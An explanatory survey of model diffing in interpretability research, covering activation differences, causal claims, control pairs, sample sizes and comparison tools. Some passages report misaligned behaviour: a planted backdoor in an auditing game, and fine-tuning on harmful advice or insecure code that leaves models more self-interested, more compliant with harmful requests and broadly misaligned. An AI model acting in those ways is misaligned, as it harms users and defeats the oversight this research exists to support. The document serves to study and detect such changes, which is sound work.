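# Comparing models and interventions side by side in interpretability research

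## What is compared and what a comparison can show

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this research compares two versions of a model, such as a language model before and after extra training, or a model with and without one of its parts. Researchers run both versions on the same text and look for places where their internal values differ. If the two versions are nearly the same, the differences are much easier to explain than the whole network. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on which two versions they compared and what they did after finding the differences.

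### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ (leaving out some normalisation steps) as

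$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention module has added its part. Since layers only ever add, the stream at layer 20 is the starting vector plus forty contributions. If two runs differ at layer 20, the gap between them is also a sum of smaller gaps, one per contribution (plus any gap in the starting vectors). That is why it makes sense to ask where a difference came from.

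An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token position. Activations change with every text, while the weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed as the model runs. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To measure how far one such set of probabilities $P$ is from another, $Q$, researchers often use the KL divergence:

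$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the value, so a reported KL divergence is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated.

Developers first train a base model to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, fine-tuning on conversations turns a base model into a chat model. When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the earlier version is the reference model and the later version is the changed model.

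Individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that approximates an activation $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. A latent may not correspond to a concept that a person would recognise, so it is better to reserve the word "feature" for the concept.

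A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position. A later head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B, so the model predicts C.

Researchers can also interfere with a run. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero, to see what the model loses. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, which may use a different prompt or model. Steering adds a scaled direction to the activations while the model generates text.

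### Two models, or one model under two conditions

To compare models with different weights, researchers run the same text through each one. The basic quantity is the activation difference, which is the changed model's activation minus the reference model's at the same layer and token. Training may have changed every weight, so the researcher knows that something changed but still has to find out what.

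A comparison within one model is the reverse case. The weights stay the same, and the researcher changes either the prompt or some internal activation. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of intervening on a set of components $S$ for an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the value put in place of the components' own activations, and $M$ is some single number read off the output, such as the gap between the logits of two candidate answers. Here the researcher knows exactly what changed, having changed it, and the unknown is what follows.

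Researchers often use both kinds of comparison in the same project. They compare models to find a suspicious layer or latent, then intervene on one of the models to test whether that layer or latent matters.

### Four claims

People draw four different conclusions from comparisons like these, and each needs more evidence than the one before it:

1. The two sides differ.
2. The difference lies in a given place, such as one layer, latent or circuit.
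3. The difference in that place causes the change in behaviour.
4. The intervention created something new in the model, and did not merely reweight what was already there.

For short, these are claims of difference, location, cause and novelty. (The ranking is about evidence and isn't strictly logical. A model could acquire a new latent that does nothing at all.)

A network small enough to check by hand shows how they can differ. It has two hidden units and one output. To compute the output, it multiplies each hidden value by a readout weight and adds the results.

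| Version | Hidden state | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (1, 0) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Changed model, after tuning | (1, 0.5) | (2, 4) | 4 |
| Changed model, second unit set to zero | (1, 0) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Third model | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Fourth model | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 4 |

The reference model gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2, and the changed model gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. If the output is the logit of one token and the only rival token has a logit of 0, the token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.07 when $P$ is the changed model's prediction and $Q$ is the reference model's, and 0.13 when the two are swapped.

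The activation difference is (0, 0.5), which is easy to locate because it is entirely in the second unit. Setting that unit to zero in the changed model returns the output to 2, which supports the causal claim. Patching 0.5 into the reference model's second unit also supports it, since the output becomes 4.

None of this shows whether tuning created something new. The reference model already had a readout weight of 4 on its second unit, so that unit could affect the output before tuning. The unit may have been active in the reference model on other inputs, and tuning may only have made it active on this one. We can't tell from a single input. Testing many inputs would help, although a unit that is inactive on every text in a test set may still be active on other texts.

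The hidden states of the reference model and the third model differ by (−1, 1), a vector of length 1.41, but both models output 2. Tuning made a difference just over a third as long, and the output doubled.

The third model is one example of a general way to change a network's weights without changing its output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. If $Q$ swaps the two hidden units, the reference model becomes the third model. Braun and colleagues had enough freedom to choose weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant while the network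 still solved its task. They also found that networks that have to withstand noise in their own weights have far less choice and must use representations that reflect the task. Two models that share their starting weights probably have less room for wholesale reshuffling than two models trained separately, but a large difference in their activations still doesn't measure how much their behaviour differs.

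The fourth model, in contrast, has the same hidden state as the reference model but a different output, because the change is in the readout. A researcher who compared only the hidden layer would find exactly zero difference and might conclude that the tuning had done nothing.

### From difference to cause

When models differ in both activations and behaviour, the comparison alone doesn't show that one difference caused the other. Training changed both, and it could have changed each separately.

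Fine-tuning seems to cause a good deal of incidental change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sorts the SAE features that flipped during fine-tuning by their relation to the training task. At layer 7, features for subject matter unrelated to the task made up 50% of the flipped features after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 40% after training on the use of software tools. They were also the largest group among the features that aligned closely with the main direction of the change. Ranking features by how much they changed would therefore have put many unrelated ones near the top. However, the paper classes features as unrelated by what they appear to encode. A feature for computer code might still help the model solve a mathematics problem, and only an intervention could show whether it does.

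*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the ladder of causal questions proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations (does A go with B?), the next covers interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top covers counterfactuals (for this particular input, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence from one rung isn't enough to establish a claim on the next. If refusals go with a certain pattern of activations in a layer, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If altering the pattern changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the pattern is *the* refusal mechanism.

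Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They judged the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use out of habit and without any causal meaning, so these are only possible overstatements. The proportion is still high enough that a reader should check what a paper did before accepting what its verbs imply.

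The most common mistake at the causal stage is to conclude that a component is necessary for a behaviour when the evidence shows only that it is sufficient. Intervening on a component can change a behaviour even if the model normally produces that behaviour another way. For example, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism that only the Llama model had. Amplifying it moved the model's answers from balanced ones to strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can therefore increase the behaviour, but these results don't suggest that the model's ordinary answers depend on it. The Qwen model had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing that feature made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square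 massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government text. Because suppression also had an effect, this is better evidence that the feature plays a causal role in the model's usual behaviour.

The distinction disappears in the toy network because it has only two units and all its arithmetic is visible. Large models have parallel routes to the same output, so removing one may change very little.

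### New, or only reweighted

It is safer to start by assuming that fine-tuning has not added anything fundamentally new to a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mainly adjusts capabilities the model already has. For example, Prakash and colleagues used patching to study how models track which object is where in a story. According to *Representational Inertia* (2026), they found that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

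Fine-tuning tends not to create new features, but it can. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature that the earlier training never taught, while the old features stay intact. The proof covers only small networks of a specific kind, so it remains open how often large language models acquire new features this way.

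Showing that a real model has gained something new is hard because it requires showing that the reference model lacks it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears in the changed model but not in the reference model. This finding doesn't establish that the changed model uses the latent, or that the reference model has no representation that could steer it towards confessing. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an apparent difference between models can also come partly from how the dictionary's training run went.

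Another approach is to try to rebuild the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version out of interpretable parts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance the reconstruction recovers. If the parts come from the base model and recovery is high, reweighting becomes the better explanation. Low recovery is more ambiguous, because the fine-tuned model may have learned something new or the researchers may have picked the wrong parts.

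### Where "model diffing" comes from

The study of what differs inside two models is usually called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that programmers use. When someone changes fifty lines of a million-line program, a diff tool shows reviewers those fifty lines so they don't have to reread the whole program. The analogy is imperfect because a list of changed weights would be nearly as long as the model and would mean nothing to a reader. A useful diff of a neural network has to describe changes in something more abstract than weights.

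Researchers compared networks long before the term "model diffing" existed, often by scoring how similar two whole sets of activations are. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024), the idea of diffing models to make safety reviews easier goes back to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, evhub's forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) put the phrase into public use. The post describes model diffing as a systematic way to find high-level conceptual differences between models, and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

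*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also describes the team's "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must then identify the alteration using only interpretability tools. This is harder than diffing because the second researcher has no reference model to compare with the altered network. Planting a known change and checking whether a method finds it is also a natural way to test diffing methods.

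The term spread after October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once, and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They described this work as preliminary. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an early follow-up by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead fine-tuned an ordinary SAE alongside the model. By August 2026, *Diff Mining* cited nine works on the subject, the oldest from 2023.

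Researchers still use the term "model diffing" in different senses. The LessWrong forum's wiki records a narrow one, the study of only the internal changes from fine-tuning, and *Diff Mining* defines the term in much the same way. Barez and colleagues apply it to any two models, and include both features or circuits that only one model has and shared ones that the two models use differently. This wider sense covers comparisons such as Anthropic's between Llama and Qwen, where neither model is an earlier version of the other. Anthropic's researchers point out that their method can't show whether developers deliberately trained in a feature found in only one model or whether it emerged unintentionally from the data.

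## Choosing the pair, the prompts and the controls

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and the choice of reference model determines which of these stages a comparison covers. Suppose a developer turns a base model into a chat model and then fine-tunes the chat model on medical advice. At any layer and token, the activation difference between the base model and the final model has two parts:

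$$h_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{base}} = (h_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{chat}}) + (h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{chat}}$ is the effect of the medical training, and $h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}$ is the effect of the chat training. Researchers who use the base model as the reference measure the sum of the two, so they can't tell which stage caused a difference. If they use the chat model, they measure only the effect of the medical training. The best reference for studying one stage of training is the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) before that stage began. The base model is the right reference for questions about all the later training together, and sometimes it is the only earlier version a developer has released.

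A reference from too early in training doesn't always hide the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests chat models fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts. An AI agent had to work out what the fine-tuning was about from clues in the activation differences. It did about equally well whether the reference was the original chat model or the base model, although the traces were fainter against the base model. But this fine-tuning was narrow and left unusually strong traces. When the researchers applied the same method to chat training, they found little or no trace of it. A final stage as broad as chat training would probably be much harder to detect against the base model.

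### Forked runs and control pairs

Even with the right reference checkpoint, the activation difference includes everything the extra training did. Some of it may come from the subject of the data, some from its format, and some from further training of any kind. To separate these effects, researchers can start two or more continuations from one checkpoint, vary a single factor and compare the resulting models. Barez and colleagues call this a forked run. If one continuation trains on harmful medical advice and the other on correct medical advice, subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels any effect the two kinds of training share.

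Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this design to study behaviour. He fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it shifted them far more than correct advice did. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so Kaplan needed the correct-advice models to rule out the possibility that any medical fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

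The closer the control data is to the target data, the more specific the conclusion can be. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. Since the code was the same in both cases, the insecure code alone can't have caused the misalignment.

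The result of a forked run also depends on when in training the fork happens. Barez and colleagues describe work by Frankle and colleagues, who restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise and measured the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, along the straight line between the weights of the two resulting models. When the fork came early, the loss could rise along the line, which suggests that the runs had settled on different solutions. When it came later, the loss tended to stay low. Similarly, Achille and colleagues found that degrading the data caused permanent deficits early in training but not later.

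A control pair is two models or runs that differ only in something that should not matter, such as two continued training runs with identical data but different random seeds. Comparing them shows how large a difference can be without a meaningful cause. Another control is a model trained on the same amount of neutral data, which shows how much change comes from further training of any sort.

| Reference | Compared with | What the difference includes |
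|---|---|---|
| Base model | Final model | All training after the base model |
| Last checkpoint before the change | Final model | The last stage, including the effects of any further training |
| Fork trained on neutral data | Fork trained on target data | The content of the target data, plus seed noise |
| Fork with one seed | Fork with another seed, same data | Seed noise only |

The simplest control for a behavioural comparison is to sample answers from one model twice. Kaplan calls this a null test, and his two samples showed no difference, as expected. Individual answers can still vary. He notes that in an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. The null test is less useful for activations, because a model computes practically the same activations each time it processes the same text. A control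 for an internal comparison therefore needs two separately trained models or two separately trained dictionaries.

### Which text the models read

Researchers can run the models on general web text, on conversations or on text from the fine-tuning domain. Web text is convenient because researchers don't have to guess what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning*, the agent's clues came from the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. But if a change appears only in certain situations, researchers need text containing those situations to find it. A latent for refusing requests, for example, may never activate on an encyclopedia article.

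Text from the target domain usually gives the strongest signal, but the researcher has to know or guess the domain first, and will then mostly find changes they already suspected. Even a carefully chosen prompt set can miss a behaviour entirely. Many researchers compromise by mixing domain text with general text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B using 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from real chatbot conversations.

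With a mixture of texts, it is better to report each kind separately, because an average can hide a change in only some of them. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary run with questions about seven kinds of misalignment. The overall score didn't change, despite clear shifts in two of the seven.

A further choice is whether both models read one fixed text or each reads its own answers. Own answers are closer to how people use the models, but they mix a change in the model with a change in what it reads. Write $A$ for the reference model, $B$ for the changed model, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for their answers, and $\bar h_A(y)$ for model $A$'s average activation over a text $y$. Then

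$$\bar h_B(y_B) - \bar h_A(y_A) = \big[\bar h_B(y_B) - \bar h_A(y_B)\big] + \big[\bar h_A(y_B) - \bar h_A(y_A)\big]$$

Only the first bracket compares the two models on the same text. The second compares the reference model's responses to two different texts, so it doesn't measure any change in the model. If fine-tuning made a model write more bulleted lists, latents for lists would be more active in the changed model, even if both models process lists the same way.

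Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on answers that the chat version wrote. Both models read the same text, but the base model might never have written it. To see whether that matters, a researcher could also run both models on the base model's answers.

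Sometimes researchers want to study the differences between the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a method in which a third model reads both sets of answers, and an SAE trained on that reader is used to find latents that activate more often on one set. Because all the activations come from the reader, the method finds differences in the two models' behaviour but shows nothing directly about their internals. The paper adapts an earlier method and gives the reader the prompt along with each answer, since an answer of "yes" could encourage someone to help a friend or to hurt one, depending on the prompt.

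The two models also need the same settings, and the choice of settings can change the result. One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, so a comparison with reasoning on would have missed most of the change.

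### Chat-template tokens

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model's training data may not include these tokens. If both models are given the template, some of the difference between them may only reflect the base model's lack of training on these tokens.

The crosscoder replication gave both models conversations with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. It considered using the template for the chat model alone, but the two models would then have read different tokens. It also left out the special token at the start of each text, because that token's activations tend to be unusually large and might have disrupted the crosscoder's training.

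They weren't sure that avoiding the template was right, since they suspected that some of the chat model's features are active mainly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues' results support that suspicion. In their crosscoder, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model activated mainly on template tokens. To test whether the activations at these tokens matter, they combined the chat model's activations at template tokens with the base model's everywhere else, and ran the mixture through the chat model's remaining layers. The predictions were at least as close to the chat model's own as when they added the most chat-specific latents to the base model's activations.

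A comparison without the chat template may miss much of what chat training changed, but using the template may produce differences that arise only because its tokens are unfamiliar to one of the models. Running the comparison with and without the template would show which results depend on it.

### How many prompts

When both models read the same prompts, researchers can subtract one model's value from the other's on each prompt, and analyse the differences. Statisticians call this a paired design. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for the same measurement on the two models, such as the activation of one latent, the variance of the difference is

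$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when prompts that give a high value in one model tend to give a high value in the other. This is likely if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. If the models read unrelated prompts, the covariance is zero and the variances add. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it takes no extra data.

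Following Miller, the number of prompts needed to detect an average difference of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A-B)}{\delta^2}$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in each model, the correlation between the models is 0.9, and the researcher wants to detect an effect of 0.1. The covariance is 0.9, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the researcher needs 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 157 prompts. With separate prompts for each model, the variance is 2 and the researcher needs about 1,570 prompts per model. In total, the paired design takes about 314 runs and the unpaired design about 3,140. The saving is smaller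 when the correlation is lower. At a correlation of 0.5, the paired design needs about 785 prompts.

Weak effects require many more prompts because the required sample size is inversely proportional to $\delta^2$. If the effect of 0.1 occurs only in conversations, and half of the prompts are web text, the average effect falls to 0.05. With the same variance, the researcher would need about 628 paired prompts.

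Models that generate answers add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions tested. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Setting the model to always choose its most likely token would remove prediction noise, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study.

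In one example close to a forked run, Wang used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis didn't distinguish them. With results paired by problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When he also averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

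These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Miller examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the overlap between questions on the same passage. Kaplan's main tests used six paraphrases of each question, so he treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent either, because they share most of their context, so 157 texts of 1,000 tokens each don't provide 157,000 independent observations.

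Testing one pair of models on more prompts makes the researcher more certain about how those two models differ, but the difference may be partly due to the random seed. To conclude that a kind of training data has a certain effect, the researcher has to repeat the fork with several seeds.

### Testing thousands of latents

The sample size above is for a single test, but researchers who compare models with a learned dictionary usually test every latent in it. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and fine-tuning changed none of them on average, testing each at the 1% level would still produce about 164 false alarms. The crosscoder in the Gemma replication also had 16,384 latents, and about 225 of them appeared specific to the chat model. The researchers identified those latents by the size of their directions, not with a significance test, so the two numbers measure different things. But 164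 false alarms would fill much of a list that long.

The same problem arises when researchers compare many models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons between the models, it found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

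The simplest correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of even one false alarm among 16,384 latents, each latent must pass at a level of about 0.000003. In the paired example, this raises the number of prompts from 157 to about 607. That is less than four times as many prompts for more than 16,000 times as many tests, so a strict correction is often affordable. (The formula is only approximate for latents that are active on very few prompts, because their averages may be far from normally distributed.)

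Researchers can also find candidates on one set of prompts and test them on another. If they retested all 164 false alarms at the 1% level on held-out prompts, fewer than two would pass on average. Held-out prompts also give a fairer estimate of the size of each effect. Among 16,384 latents with no real change, about one will differ by more than four standard errors by chance, and it will rank at or near the top by size even though its expected difference on new prompts is zero.

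Kaplan had chosen two kinds of misalignment for further study because they shifted most in the preliminary run, so he similarly wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. For internal comparisons, *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the possibility that a circuit found with one dataset reflects accidental features of that dataset rather than the concept it is supposed to capture.

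### Results that change from run to run

Held-out prompts don't help if the dictionary's features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If a researcher trained one such SAE on the reference model and another on the changed model, and counted every latent without a match as exclusive, about 92,000 latents would look exclusive even if the two models were identical.

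Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in either almost all of the other SAEs or almost none, and the first group was larger.

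The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model's predictions. This is only partly reassuring for model diffing, because the change a researcher is looking for may also be rare. However, as a group, the unstable latents of one SAE covered much the same region of activation space as those of another. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently, so a claim about the region may hold across seeds even if a claim about a single latent doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from several SAEs and keeping those that reappeared most often.

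Circuit measurements also vary between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small contributes to a task by patching it on one input at a time. Even when they computed the effects exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With a faster approximation that researchers often use instead, the variation was often larger than the average.

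To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets, which imitate newly collected data by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. On average across their models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. This gives a noise floor for comparing circuits between models. They recommend that researchers repeat their analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and report how much the circuits vary.

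## What the software tools put side by side

Most software for comparing models shows two columns, one for each version. Some tools fill the columns with predictions, and others with weights or activations. Some compute a number for each difference, while others show two pictures side by side and leave the user to spot what changed.

### Predictions and answers

Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) runs in a web browser. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues designed it to show either two or more models on the same data or one model on two examples (*The Language Interpretability Tool*, 2020). To compare two examples, the user pins one as a reference and then selects another. When the user compares two models, some single-model panels appear twice, once for each model, according to the *UI Guide* by PAIR, the Google team behind LIT. Other panels, such as the table of accuracy scores, show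 both models together.

LIT users compare the duplicated panels by eye, but the tool's confusion matrix can count disagreements between models. A confusion matrix is a grid that usually sorts examples by a model's prediction and the correct answer. In LIT, the user can instead set the axes to two models' predictions. Each cell off the diagonal then contains examples on which the models disagree, and clicking the cell selects them.

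These counts are useful because overall scores can hide a lot of disagreement. In *DeepCompare*, Murugesan, Malik and colleagues compared two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with accuracies of 76.3% and 76.5%. With those scores, the networks could disagree on as few as 0.2% of the reviews, or on as many as 47.2% if they never got the same review wrong. One did slightly better on negative reviews and the other on positive ones.

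For language models, Strobelt's *LMdiff* (2021) compares two models token by token. The simplest comparison of this kind uses the probability that each model gave to the token that actually came next. If $A$ is the reference model, $B$ is the changed model and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the difference is

$$d_t = \log P_B(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that token. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, $d_t$ is log 2, or about 0.69. Adding up $d_t$ over a whole text gives the logarithm of how many times likelier the text is under the changed model.

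However, $d_t$ depends only on the probabilities given to the token that came next. Suppose both models give "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The reference model gives 0.4 to "Lyon" and 0.1 to "London", and the changed model swaps those two probabilities. If the next token is "Paris", $d_t$ is zero, but the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.42. A display that colours tokens by $d_t$ wouldn't show this change.

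Digital Humanities Now's *LLMBench* presents a newer browser tool for scholars who want to read models' outputs closely. Its Compare mode also uses token log probabilities. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Liu and Kallarackal, 2024) introduces a tool that works with whole answers and helps users understand when and why one model does better than a baseline. Neither tool compares the models' internals.

### Weights and activations

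DeepCompare also shows the inside of the two networks. Murugesan and colleagues designed it after interviewing five machine learning researchers, who had to repeat their error analysis for each model. The tool draws a heat map of one layer, in which colour shows the weights and size shows the activations on a selected review. When the user picks a neuron, the tool sorts the reviews by how strongly they activate it.

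The two film-review networks had different architectures, so there is no reason to expect neuron 49 in one to do the same job as neuron 49 in the other. The user has to look for similar patterns by eye.

A tool can avoid this problem by comparing relationships between items. *Embedding Comparator* presents a system that takes two sets of embeddings, which are vectors that represent items such as words. For each item, the system finds the nearest neighbours in both sets and computes how similar the two groups are. If a word's ten nearest neighbours are mostly different after fine-tuning, the model has probably changed how it represents that word. Reordering the entries of every vector in a set in the same way doesn't change the result, because all the distances stay the same. The system sped up comparisons in an evaluation with 15 participants.

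science-of-finetuning's *Diffing Toolkit*, the software behind *Narrow Finetuning*, was built specifically for model diffing. In its dashboard, the user picks a base model, a fine-tuned variant and a method, then explores results that the researcher has already computed. Users can also try their own text and steering vectors on both models live. aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, a later copy, has nine methods, ranging from the KL divergence at each token to crosscoders. These methods compute differences directly, but a person or the toolkit's AI agent still has to work out what a highly ranked token or latent means.

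### One model before and after an intervention

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger lets a researcher ablate part of a small language model and compare the run before and after. Mossing, Bills and colleagues built it to answer questions such as why a model outputs one token instead of another. It finds neurons, attention heads and SAE latents that contribute to the choice, and shows automatically generated explanations of what activates them. The researcher has to judge whether an explanation is right. The inference code in *transformer-debugger* (2024) is for GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, so using the tool with newer models requires further programming.

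NNsight is a Python library for scripting interventions. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, represent an experiment as an intervention graph. "Getters" in the graph take values out of the model's computation, and "setters" put values back in. A setter can't use a value that depends on its own result, because that would create a loop. In the paper's example, the researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

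The same script can run on the researcher's own computer or on NDIF, a remote service that hosts large models. The remote option helps with comparisons because two large models may not fit on the researcher's hardware. Later versions of NNsight changed how scripts run. In version 0.6.2, the researcher's code runs in a separate thread that waits for each value as the model computes it. That version can also create an edited model while leaving the original unchanged, so the researcher can run both on the same prompt. NNsight has no fixed display, so the researcher decides what to calculate and plot.

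### Libraries, feature browsers and upkeep

TransformerLens, another Python library, gives researchers access to models' activations. Version 3.0, announced in April, supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models (TransformerLens, 2026). A researcher can run two models and subtract their activations, but has to write the code for the comparison.

Neuronpedia is a website for exploring the latents of trained dictionaries. Its main menu includes tools for steering and for tracing circuits, but none for comparing two models. A latent's page lists other latents with similar directions, and the site links to a community project, NP-Feature-Compare, that shows two latents side by side. Two latents with similar descriptions may still behave differently, so comparing them this way doesn't replace running two models on the same text.

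Several of the older tools have had little recent development.

| Tool | What the user can compare | Latest recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | Two or more models, or one model on two examples | Version 1.3 in October 2024, then 1.3.1 |
| LMdiff | Two language models, token by token | Code change in December 2023 |
| LLM Comparator | Two models' answers | Archived |
| Transformer Debugger | One model before and after an ablation | Code change in June 2024 |
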